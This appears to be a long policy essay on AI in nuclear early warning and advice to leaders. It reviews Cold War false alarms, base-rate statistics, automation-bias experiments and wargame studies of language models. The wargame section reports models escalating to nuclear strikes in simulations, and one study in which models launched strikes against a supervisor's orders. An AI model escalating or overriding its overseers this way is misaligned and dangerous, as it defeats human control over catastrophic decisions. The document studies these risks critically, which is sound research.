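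*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several tools of this kind. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. Other software could compare the infrared light of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier launches, or monitor the sensors for odd readings that suggest a broken instrument. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and look for connections that analysts might miss.

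Faster software might also give leaders more time. *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) gives the usual reason for wanting it, that people presumably choose better when they have longer to think. But software cannot remove all the delay in missile warning, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile until the missile rises above the radar's horizon. On Blair's timetable, that happens between minutes 10 and 15. If software finished the assessment and briefing by minute 5, the president would have only the satellite report to rely on for the next five to ten minutes. The extra time would help a president who was willing to wait for the radar.

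In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) fear that AI would flood leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots. If so, a president with twelve minutes and forty reports might decide no better than one with seven minutes and one clear briefing.

Agahi also separates detecting a launch, which AI may do well, from judging whether the launch is a threat, which depends on political and military context. In January 1995, Russian radar crews correctly detected a rocket launched from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the crews, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Better radar would not have helped, but a telephone call or a program with access to the Norwegian notice might have.

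### The false alarms of 1960 to 1983

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. The political scientist Nathan Orlando retells the episode in "Salvific User Error" (*Survival* 68.2, April-May 2026), which the Russian outlet RTVI summarised with long quotations. The radar signals had bounced off the Moon as it rose over Norway, and the station corrected its report before NORAD, the North American air defence command, had informed the president. Officers also had reason to doubt the report because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting.

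A better machine would have recognised this false alarm. A radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, while an echo from a missile comes back in a small fraction of a second, so one extra rule can filter out lunar echoes. But the engineers had not thought of the Moon, and a certainty of 99.9% meant little if the calculation left out the true explanation.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed realistic data of a large Soviet attack under way. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Officers then contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that none of them had detected anything. Data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. A program trained to recognise a Soviet attack would not have helped, and might have reported one with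 high confidence, because the exercise imitated what such a program would look for. Keeping test data off the live system would have prevented the alarm, and automatically comparing the screens with the raw sensor readings would have exposed it as false.

Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's own sensors showed nothing, and the numbers on the screens kept changing in ways that made no military sense. It happened again three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a cheap chip in a communications computer. NORAD's routine messages to the other command posts included a field for the number of incoming missiles, normally filled with zeros, and the failing chip had put twos there. Ordinary error-checking, in which a computer confirms that a message arrived as it was sent, would have caught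 the fault without any artificial intelligence.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American Minuteman missiles. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the alert carried the system's highest confidence level. The signals actually came from sunlight on clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought that a real first strike would use far more missiles, and he noticed that ground radars had not picked any up. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that he also knew the system was new and little tested.

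A machine could have copied some of Petrov's reasoning. Software that tracked the angles between the sun, the clouds and the satellite could have flagged the conditions as suspicious, and a simple rule could have held the alarm until a radar confirmed it. His reasoning that a real attack would involve more missiles is harder to automate. If designers wrote a rule to disbelieve any attack of five missiles or fewer, an enemy who learned of the rule could fire five at the Kremlin and the system would dismiss the warning. A person can treat a small number of missiles as some evidence of a false alarm on one occasion without committing to do so every time.

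In War on the Rocks in August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz grant that Cold War alarms could have led to mistaken retaliation if people had not caught them. This does not show that only people could have caught them. Better engineering would have stopped every one of these alarms or made it much less convincing. In the two American cases, in 1979 and 1980, that engineering would have been ordinary and rule-based, because the false data entered after the sensors had worked correctly. Each time, people recognized the alarm as false by comparing it with a second source of information. The record is also a biased sample, because if everyone had believed an alarm, nobody would have survived to record it.

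### VRYAN and the problem of biased inputs

The Soviet Union also tried to use a computer model to judge how likely an attack was. The KGB called the model VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack, and Operation RYaN gathered intelligence for it. According to a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model weighed some 40,000 factors and expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. The KGB expected the United States to be more tempted to strike first as this figure fell. By 1984 it was about 45 percent.

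KGB officers abroad had orders to look for signs that the West was preparing for war, such as lights burning late in government offices or unusual drives for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues sent in alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then read the reports as confirmation.

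A more advanced program would not have corrected this. More reports help when their errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out. KGB officers erred in one direction, so each further report made the computer's assessment worse. They also had little reason to report the evenings when the office lights were off. A modern learning system trained on the same officers' reports would have reproduced the bias caused by their reluctance to contradict headquarters. A Politburo member could have asked a nervous officer what he really thought, but he could not have seen this bias by looking at the index.

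### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare enough. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Let *p* be the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system detects an attack if there is one, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. The chance that an alarm is true is then

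*d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and that the system detects 99.9% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be on average one real attack and about a hundred false alarms, so an alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real.

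Perfect detection would hardly change this, because the system already catches nearly every attack. Even if false alarms were reduced a hundredfold, to one every 2,700 years, an alarm would still have only about a 50% chance of being true.

The answer also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, as these examples show. They all assume that the system detects 99.9% of attacks.

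| Daily chance of attack | Daily chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |

In a grave crisis the chance of attack on a given day might be one in 1,000, and an alarm would deserve much more belief than in a quiet year. But a crisis also makes false alarms more common, because forces are moving, missiles may be flying for other reasons and someone may be jamming the radars. If false alarms rise faster than the danger of attack, as in the last row, an alarm in a crisis deserves little belief. A program like VRYAN can also lead leaders to misjudge an alarm, even if the satellites work as well as before. If slanted reports persuade them that the daily chance of attack is one in 10,000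 when it is really one in a million, they will think an alarm is as likely to be true as false, when the chance that it is true is only 1%.

The assumed rate of one false alarm in 27 years is lower than the historical rate. Between October 1960 and September 1983, the United States and the Soviet Union together had at least five serious false alarms, counting the two of June 1980 separately. That is about one per country every nine years, and it excludes any alarms that governments have kept secret.

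Requiring a second, independent sensor to confirm an alarm reduces false alarms far more than a hundredfold improvement in the first sensor would. If a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm one day in 10,000, for unrelated reasons, both will do so on the same day only once in a hundred million days. An alarm from both is then about 99% likely to be true. Requiring both sensors to agree slightly increases the chance of missing an attack. If each sensor misses one attack in a thousand, the combined system will miss about two in a thousand.

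This result depends on the sensors failing independently, and sensor fusion could weaken that independence. Suppose one false alarm in a hundred comes from a shared cause that makes both sensors appear to report an attack. The 99% then drops back to about 50%. The exercise data of 1979 and the chip of 1980 were both shared causes. If a single program combines the satellite and radar data before anyone sees them, an error in that program would be another. A centre could still use the program if officers can also see what each sensor reported on its own.

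A state may never get close enough to certainty that an alarm is true to justify launching on it. The experts Boulanin brought together pointed out that AI mostly worsens old risks, so old remedies still apply. One remedy they named was lowering the alert status of nuclear forces. A government that does not need to launch within half an hour can wait to find out whether an alarm with a 50% chance of being true is real.

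### Testing a system without any attacks

There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so there are no recordings of one. Ordinary measures of a learning system's accuracy are almost useless here, because a program that always output "no attack", without using any data, would have been right every day since the intercontinental missile was invented.

Engineers can use recordings of test launches to measure how well a program recognises a single missile, but they can only simulate an attack in which hundreds of missiles rise at once while some radars have failed and others are under attack. As with an automated launch system, nobody could run the program for long enough to confirm a very low rate of false alarms. Testing detection would be harder still, because to be 95% confident that a system detects 99.9% of attacks, its builders would have to see it catch about 3,000 attacks in a row.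 In principle, they would have to start the count again whenever they added a satellite or retrained the program.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) also discusses the missing data. A more capable model may draw better conclusions from related examples, such as ordinary rocket launches, but nobody can check beforehand whether its conclusions would be right in a real attack.

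The conditions that matter most are likely to be unfamiliar ones. Moonrise and an unlucky angle of sunlight were common natural events, but they caused false alarms in warning systems that were new. People are also bad at foreseeing such events, which is why the designers missed them. But a puzzled officer can telephone the radar station, while a program can do so only if someone has given it a way to.

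Deliberate deception differs from random faults because an enemy can study the warning system's weaknesses and choose when to exploit them. An attacker would want the system to miss a real attack, and a third party that wanted two other states to fight might want it to report a false one. A government can learn very little about either risk from peacetime tests. Dumbacher argues, in an essay that the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg summarised, that people should keep control of early warning until engineers have dealt with spoofing and with AI systems' tendency to produce false statements. She also worries that a deepfake, a convincing fabricated video or recording, could persuade a leader that an attack was coming. Human control does not help much against a forgery good enough to fool the person in charge.

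### What the experiments on automation bias found

If machines will sometimes be wrong, a lot depends on whether people notice. People may accept a machine's output too readily (automation bias) and let a false alarm through, or reject output that deserves trust (algorithm aversion) and dismiss a real one. Depp and Scharre give the example of the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003. People were in the loop both times, but they did not fully understand the system they were supposed to control.

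*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people follow such advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds per picture and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, a team member then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether that team member had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

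Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI would change their answer after an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people who knew a little and 16% for those who knew the most. They read this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

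The curve is believable, but it is a weak guide to behaviour in a warning centre. Changing an answer is not in itself automation bias, because the advice was often right. Participants got only about 53% of the practice rounds correct, when guessing would give 50%, so many of them had good reason to take advice from anyone. The top end of the curve rests on few people, since only 25 participants answered both of the study's quiz questions about AI correctly. The well-tested human analyst changed more minds than any other adviser, and people preferred the algorithm only when the researchers described both advisers as still in testing. Some of what looks like excessive trust in machines may be deference to a colleague who sounds sure.

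For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. The researchers also estimated the rates for wrong advice alone, adjusting for differences between the groups such as age and practice scores, and got about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

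The cadets also gave more weight to how well-tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it had not, while the young civilians barely distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference to the cadets. These results are encouraging because they suggest that officers can learn to match their trust to the evidence. But the study cannot show that West Point's training was the cause, because the army had selected the cadets before training them, and they were better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the civilians.

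Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably too high. If it were accurate, too much distrust would be far more common than too much trust. The researchers meant to count only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, with a 44% chance of receiving AI advice in each round. That makes about 519 trials before applying the filter, and they counted 516. The count therefore seems to include cadets who were right from the beginning, saw that the algorithm agreed and kept their answer.

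Neither experiment tested whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alert, which in missile warning would mean missing a real attack because the screen was blank. No lives depended on the participants' answers, and they saw ten pictures in a few minutes, whereas a warning officer may watch a quiet screen for years. Depp and Scharre think it unrealistic to expect someone to sit passively for hours while a machine works, then suddenly spot its mistake and take over.

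### Trust in a machine that is nearly always right

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI. The curve from the nine-country survey partly supports this. But Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Both findings can be true, because people who have used many AI systems learn to expect mistakes, but ten years with one excellent system teaches its user not to expect them.

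An early-warning officer is closer to the second case. Suppose that better software cut false alarms from one in nine years to one in ninety. Most officers would then never see one in their careers, and would have little practice at recognising one. The number of false alarms would fall by 90%, but the danger would fall by less if officers were more likely to believe each remaining alarm. If they disbelieved nine in ten false alarms under the old system and none under the new one, the danger would not fall at all. Exercises with planted faults could keep officers sceptical, although the events of 1979 show that exercises carry their own risk.

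The wording on the screen may also matter. Depp and Scharre imagine a program that detects a missile being filled with fuel. It could display "fueling", which describes what the sensors have picked up, or "preparing to launch", which is a conclusion about what the enemy intends. An analyst who reads "fueling" is more likely to look for further evidence.

Officers can exercise this kind of caution only if they know that a machine produced the information. In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces in the Middle East had come close to boarding a Chinese ship that spring because of a false intelligence report. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays the CNN story, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which wrongly identified it as components for nuclear weapons. The analyst then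 used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used AI to write it.

The story rests on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. If it is accurate, the officers who prepared the operation trusted what looked like a human colleague's work, which is not automation bias in the usual sense. Training them to be wary of algorithms would have made no difference, but a note at the top of the report that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted the check much earlier. The same problem could arise in nuclear warning if a president received an assessment that combined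 sensor data with a model's guesses without marking which was which.

### Whether breaking the rules has kept people safe

Orlando draws a bolder conclusion from the false alarms, arguing that people prevented nuclear war by using common sense instead of following their instructions. He thinks human doubt, fear and caution help keep deterrence stable, even though they look like imperfections in a chain of command. He accepts AI for analysing data and making systems more dependable, but wants to keep it away from launch decisions, partly because it copes badly with situations nobody anticipated.

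The historical evidence for this is thinner than it first appears. In 1960, 1979 and 1980, American officers caught the errors by checking with the radar stations and satellites, as procedure required. Petrov is the remaining case, and accounts of what he did differ. Orlando writes that standard procedure required him to report the launch to his superiors, and that he took no action. Depp and Scharre write that he reported a malfunction. If so, he did pass on a report, adding his own assessment of what the screen showed. Chatham House says that he received an official reprimand for not following protocol, which suggests that his superiors, at least, thought he had broken it.

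Orlando also believes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported an attack. Tension was extremely high, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Still, his superiors would have had the same reasons for doubt as Petrov, and within minutes the ground radars would have shown no missiles. Petrov made a dangerous situation safer, but nobody can know how close it came to war.

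People also depart from the rules, or from what their instruments show, with terrible results. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. Petrov also overruled a machine, but he had a reason to think that particular machine was unreliable, and disbelieving it meant he avoided provoking anyone. The Vincennes crew fired because they disbelieved their system and thought they were under attack.

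This suggests a narrower version of Orlando's argument that is easier to defend. An officer's freedom to disregard an alarm is valuable because nearly every alarm of nuclear attack will be false. That reason does not justify a freedom to act when the machine reports no attack. A state could therefore let any officer in the warning chain hold back an alarm for a second look, but require several people and independent sensors to raise one. This would weaken the "always" half of the requirement, because an officer might some day hold back a true alarm. That mistake would be much less serious for a state whose submarines would survive the attack than for one whose missiles would not.

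## AI advice to people deciding on nuclear use

Once an attack looks real, a president has only minutes to decide how to respond. Software could help by summarising thousands of reports, predicting how the opponent would react to each possible move, or ranking the options. It could do much more in a crisis that built up over days before any launch. The president would still choose, so a person would remain in the loop. But someone who reads only a summary cannot know what it leaves out, and ranking the options requires some view of how many lives an ally's territory is worth.

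Recent work on the subject mostly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They learn from huge amounts of text, so they can write a plausible staff paper on almost any crisis, including one that has never happened.

### What nuclear forces want and what they use

General Cotton's wish to speed up decisions at Strategic Command fits a wider Pentagon strategy, published in 2022, for linking sensors and commanders across the armed services. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), the strategy relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information, and one of its five lines of effort is to bring NC3 into the same system. The strategy does not show that the Pentagon has connected these systems, and in 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, was still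 recommending that the Pentagon develop a way to measure its progress.

Public evidence of current use is vaguer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than sixty specialists that February. The participants assumed that AI is already in parts of NC3, but the summary does not identify the systems. Its list of uses describes monitoring in the present tense, but advice to the president only as something AI may provide.

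In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp revisited the article they had written two years earlier. They judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued on using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack. The department was focusing its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran.

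None of these accounts describes a language model that ranks nuclear options for a president. The military now uses AI widely for intelligence, so it is reasonable to infer that officers with nuclear duties sometimes read analysis that AI helped to write, but no official confirms this in these accounts.

Even less is public about other countries. When War on the Rocks asked how far other nuclear powers had gone, Scharre and Depp began with China's 2024 agreement that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. That agreement leaves open what software Chinese staffs use to prepare advice. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the US National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how each military is adopting AI is "obviously a well-kept secret".

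American policy touches on advice. In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who had proposed such a statement while working at the White House, recalled that Pentagon officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would let AI make such decisions. He disagrees with people who read the promise as a ban on AI in NC3. He wants AI throughout the system but would leave the decision to the president. On his reading, a program could draft the president's briefing as long as a person took responsibility for it.

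### Simulated crises before 2026

Researchers have tested language models by having them play national leaders in a crisis. Rivera and colleagues did this in 2024 with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. As Fujimoto and Benz describe it, the models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another program worked out the consequences. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, but peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare. Xu and colleagues reported similar behaviour in twelve newer models in 2025. In their simulations, models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

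To judge such results, we need to know what people would do in the same position. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that they found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. The models also failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. That is a serious weakness in an adviser, who may have to explain why one foreign leader would back down where another would not.

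### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate experiment with no human participants. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns.

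On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 possible actions, and Payne gave each one a number that the models could not see. Complete surrender was −95, a return to pre-crisis positions was 0, a nuclear strike on a single military target was 450, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. A player won by gaining a large enough lead in territory, or by being ahead when time ran out. Once a player took any action at the nuclear level, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Only that player knew it was an accident.

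At least one side reached level 450 or above in 20 of the 21 games. Payne counts all of these as nuclear use, but the range includes two actions, at 850 and 950, that only threaten an attack. He mentions three occasions when a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if nobody went on to use one in those games, 17 of the 21 games still included a nuclear strike. In the one game that stayed below 450, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

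| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached level 450 or above | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached level 850 or above | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The win counts exclude games in which a model played itself. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents, after choosing actions at 725 and 950.

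After an action at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated on the next move only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions below zero, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender.

GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. It reached level 450 in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Against Claude, it lost all three open-ended games and won all three with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, three wins in six games would all fall in the deadline games by chance one time in twenty, so the evidence for an effect is fairly good but not overwhelming.

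The scenarios also differed in ways other than the deadline. In one scenario with a deadline, Payne told both players that the other was about to attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, he wrote that a leader facing national annihilation had to consider all options. All three all-out wars happened in those two scenarios. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. However, the invitations to use nuclear weapons do not fully explain the escalation, because eight of the nine open-ended games also reached level 450.

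### Why the models escalated

The models mostly justified escalation by citing their reputation or an opportunity that was about to disappear. When Claude played a declining power, it argued that a retreat would invite challenges around the world. Gemini described its unpredictability as an asset. GPT-5.2 confined one set of nuclear strikes to military targets and called them "controlled", just before an accident turned them into all-out war.

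Many of these reasons came from Payne's instructions. In the alliance scenario, he had written that allies would desert a leader who backed down. Gemini's comments on its "intuitive with bravado" style repeated the description of the leader it was playing. Claude justified one threat against cities by citing its role as the aggressor and the instruction that the opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that the models took turns playing both leaders and kept their distinct habits in both roles. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show that they would be as warlike if the script did not make retreat a disaster.

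The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that chose the higher-numbered action gained territory in proportion to the gap, so a player who answered an invasion with a concession lost ground, while a nuclear strike usually gained it. Threats against cities had their full effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear combat destroyed a player's forces, but the rules Payne sets out include no penalty for dead civilians. The models could not see the formula, but they saw the results after every turn, and a person who wanted to win might have learned to play the same way.

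Payne's games had no human players, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game. In one scenario of Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer's war games, the groups of people who could hack their opponent launched nuclear attacks far less often than Payne's models did, but the rules differed too much for the comparison to prove much. Payne could settle much of this by having officers and officials play his scenarios with the same scoring.

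### From playing a leader to advising one

The models in these experiments gave orders, but a leader can reject an adviser's recommendation. A model that plays an aggressive premier because a researcher asked it to might give cautious advice to a president who asked for the risks of each option. The high rate of nuclear use in Payne's games is therefore a poor estimate of how often the same models would recommend a nuclear strike as advisers.

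The sensitivity to wording is more relevant to real advice. In a crisis, a staff officer would have to describe the situation to the program, and an officer who thought it was the last chance to act might well say so. The program could then return the officer's own assumption as a recommendation, and the president might mistake it for independent support. If there were time, asking the question in several different wordings would expose the problem.

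GPT-5.2's behaviour also suggests that a test without a deadline could mislead. Officials who tried the model only in slow, open-ended exercises would have seen a restrained adviser. A launch-on-warning decision always has a deadline, so a realistic test would need one too. The specialists convened by the Federation of American Scientists wanted evaluators to test the person and the program together in realistic conditions, instead of the program alone, because language models can be very good at one task and unexpectedly poor at the next.

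Payne's models have better forecasting scores, but on a loose measure. Claude's predictions of its opponents' moves fell within 50 points of the actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. The numbers for conventional actions lie so close together that a model that predicted artillery exchanges and limited air strikes (60) would be within 50 points even if the opponent launched an all-out conventional war (100).

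The forecasts also failed at some of the most important moments. One turn before a deadline, Claude held a large lead, interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve might be weakening, and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but predicted another threat just before GPT-5.2 struck. A leader who had seen such a program forecast correctly for weeks would have good reason to trust its next forecast, even if that one was wrong. And since the models were predicting other language models, even their correct forecasts are weak evidence of how well they would predict a human leader.

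All three models already have successors, which may behave differently, so each version needs its own tests. Newer models are not necessarily safer, given Xu and colleagues' finding about better reasoning, but the next version of GPT may not share GPT-5.2's reaction to deadlines.

### Whether advice could slow a crisis

The current procedure is a low standard for AI to beat. A president who has never practised the decision hears a hurried briefing and chooses from prepared options. Software could suggest options that a tired officer might forget, such as telephoning the other leader, sending bombers into the air or waiting for confirmation from a second sensor. It could also estimate how many people each option would kill. If the leader learned of an acceptable way to wait, the advice would slow the crisis.

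This benefit depends on which options the leader sees. Payne's models never proposed a ceasefire, although that option was on their list every turn. A president shown the whole list by a similar program could choose the ceasefire, but if the program showed only the three options it ranked highest, the ceasefire would probably be missing, and the president might not realise it had been left out. A program that lists options without ranking them is slower to use, but it leaves more of the decision to the leader.

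The same software is probably more useful before a crisis. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how conflicts escalate, but opposes reducing the human role in launch decisions. Planners could run a proposed troop movement through hundreds of simulated crises and examine those that ended badly. They would have weeks to find out whether a bad ending reflected a real danger or a quirk of the model.

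Faster advice during a crisis may simply produce faster decisions. One panellist at the Federation's meeting argued that delay can calm a confrontation, because it gives diplomats and other human contacts time to work. The participants thought AI support for decisions could carry extreme risks, much greater than those of AI in research. They also worried about tools whose purpose gradually becomes more dangerous. A program that summarises intelligence could come to suggest responses after a few software updates, without anyone deciding that it should advise on nuclear war. The Federation proposes a new review and new tests before any such change.

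Texas National Security Review's *Strategic Stability* (2026) covers how leaders think under pressure and includes a roundtable on new technologies. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) argue in their introduction, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, that these technologies undermine the assumption that rational rivals will deter each other. Rose McDermott's contribution, according to its abstract, describes four biases in leaders: overconfidence, the planning fallacy (expecting one's plans to go better than such plans usually do), the illusion of validity (trusting a judgement more than its evidence deserves) and the prominence effect (letting the most easily defended goal outweigh all the others).

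An AI adviser could help with some of these problems, for instance by reporting how similar plans turned out in the past. It could also make them worse. Fluent analysis can make weak evidence look strong, and a program asked how to protect national security may treat that as the only goal. Jacquelyn Schneider writes in her roundtable paper that the cyberattacks most likely to cause escalation are those that exploit leaders' trust in their data. An enemy could mislead a president by corrupting the reports a program summarises, without tampering with the program itself.

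### Whether experience would make advice safer

Horowitz, in the same roundtable, argues that the danger may be greatest early on and fall as militaries gain experience. He describes three periods in how people trust a technology. At first they expect too much of it, so they rely on it where they should not and miss its errors. After some failures they trust it too little, even as it improves. Eventually their expectations match what it can do. His example of too little trust is the Union army in the American Civil War, whose generals kept using muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available.

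This would mean that the worst time to introduce AI advice on nuclear use is when enthusiasm for AI is greatest. Horowitz thinks the danger peaks when a technology is promising enough for militaries to deploy but still has serious flaws. He also sees a danger in the period of distrust, since leaders might ignore a program that could have exposed a false alarm. Some distrust may still be useful, because an officer who slightly underrates a good program will keep checking its work. Horowitz thinks training can shorten the dangerous period, and that militaries have a strong interest in weapons that work and stay under their control. He accepts that there is too little evidence to show whether AI will make nuclear war more or less likely.

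His argument is more convincing for missile warning than for advice. Warning officers can compare a program's output with thousands of real rocket launches, just as soldiers who distrusted a new rifle could test it by firing it. No president has had to decide whether to answer a nuclear attack, so nobody can learn from experience whether a program's advice on that decision is good. Exercises can show whether leaders understand the advice and notice planted errors, but the designers of the exercise have to decide what the right answer was.

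Militaries will gain most of their experience with AI advice in the conventional planning and intelligence work that Scharre and Depp describe. Some of what they learn will carry over, such as the habit of asking where a claim came from. But an officer who has seen a program plan air strikes well for several years may trust it on nuclear escalation, where it has no record. Models are also replaced often, so an officer who has learned one model's weaknesses may have to start again with the next. A military could avoid this by keeping the same model for a decade, but that model would then be much less capable than those its rivals could buy.

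## Nuclear threats made more believable by automation

An AI adviser leaves the decision with a leader, but a leader might instead hand the decision to a machine to make a nuclear threat more believable. Nuclear coercion uses such threats to stop another state from acting (deterrence) or to make it act (compellence). Lowther and McGiffin's proposal was defensive, but an aggressor could also use an automated threat, for example to keep other countries out of a war it had started.

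### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

Few people doubt that a nuclear power might retaliate for the destruction of its own cities, but threats about anything else are harder to believe. The economist Thomas Schelling very tentatively placed the dividing line at the national border, in a passage reproduced in the Isegoria blog post *Nations have been known to bluff*. He thought that a threat to defend the homeland is credible even if nobody states it, while a government has to work to make others believe its threats about places abroad.

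Suppose that Russia invades Estonia and threatens to fire a nuclear missile at Britain if Britain intervenes. British submarines could retaliate, so carrying out the threat might lead to the destruction of Moscow. The British government can ignore the threat, reasoning that Vladimir Putin would rather lose Estonia than Moscow. Carrying out a threat against a country without nuclear weapons is less suicidal, but the attacker might still expect sanctions, lost allies and the stigma of breaking the long tradition of not using nuclear weapons.

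*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives the standard reasons why compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A government that obeys a demand to act gives in publicly, while one that is deterred can claim it never meant to act. States also tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new, and a concession may leave them weaker when the next demand arrives.

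### When a target should give in

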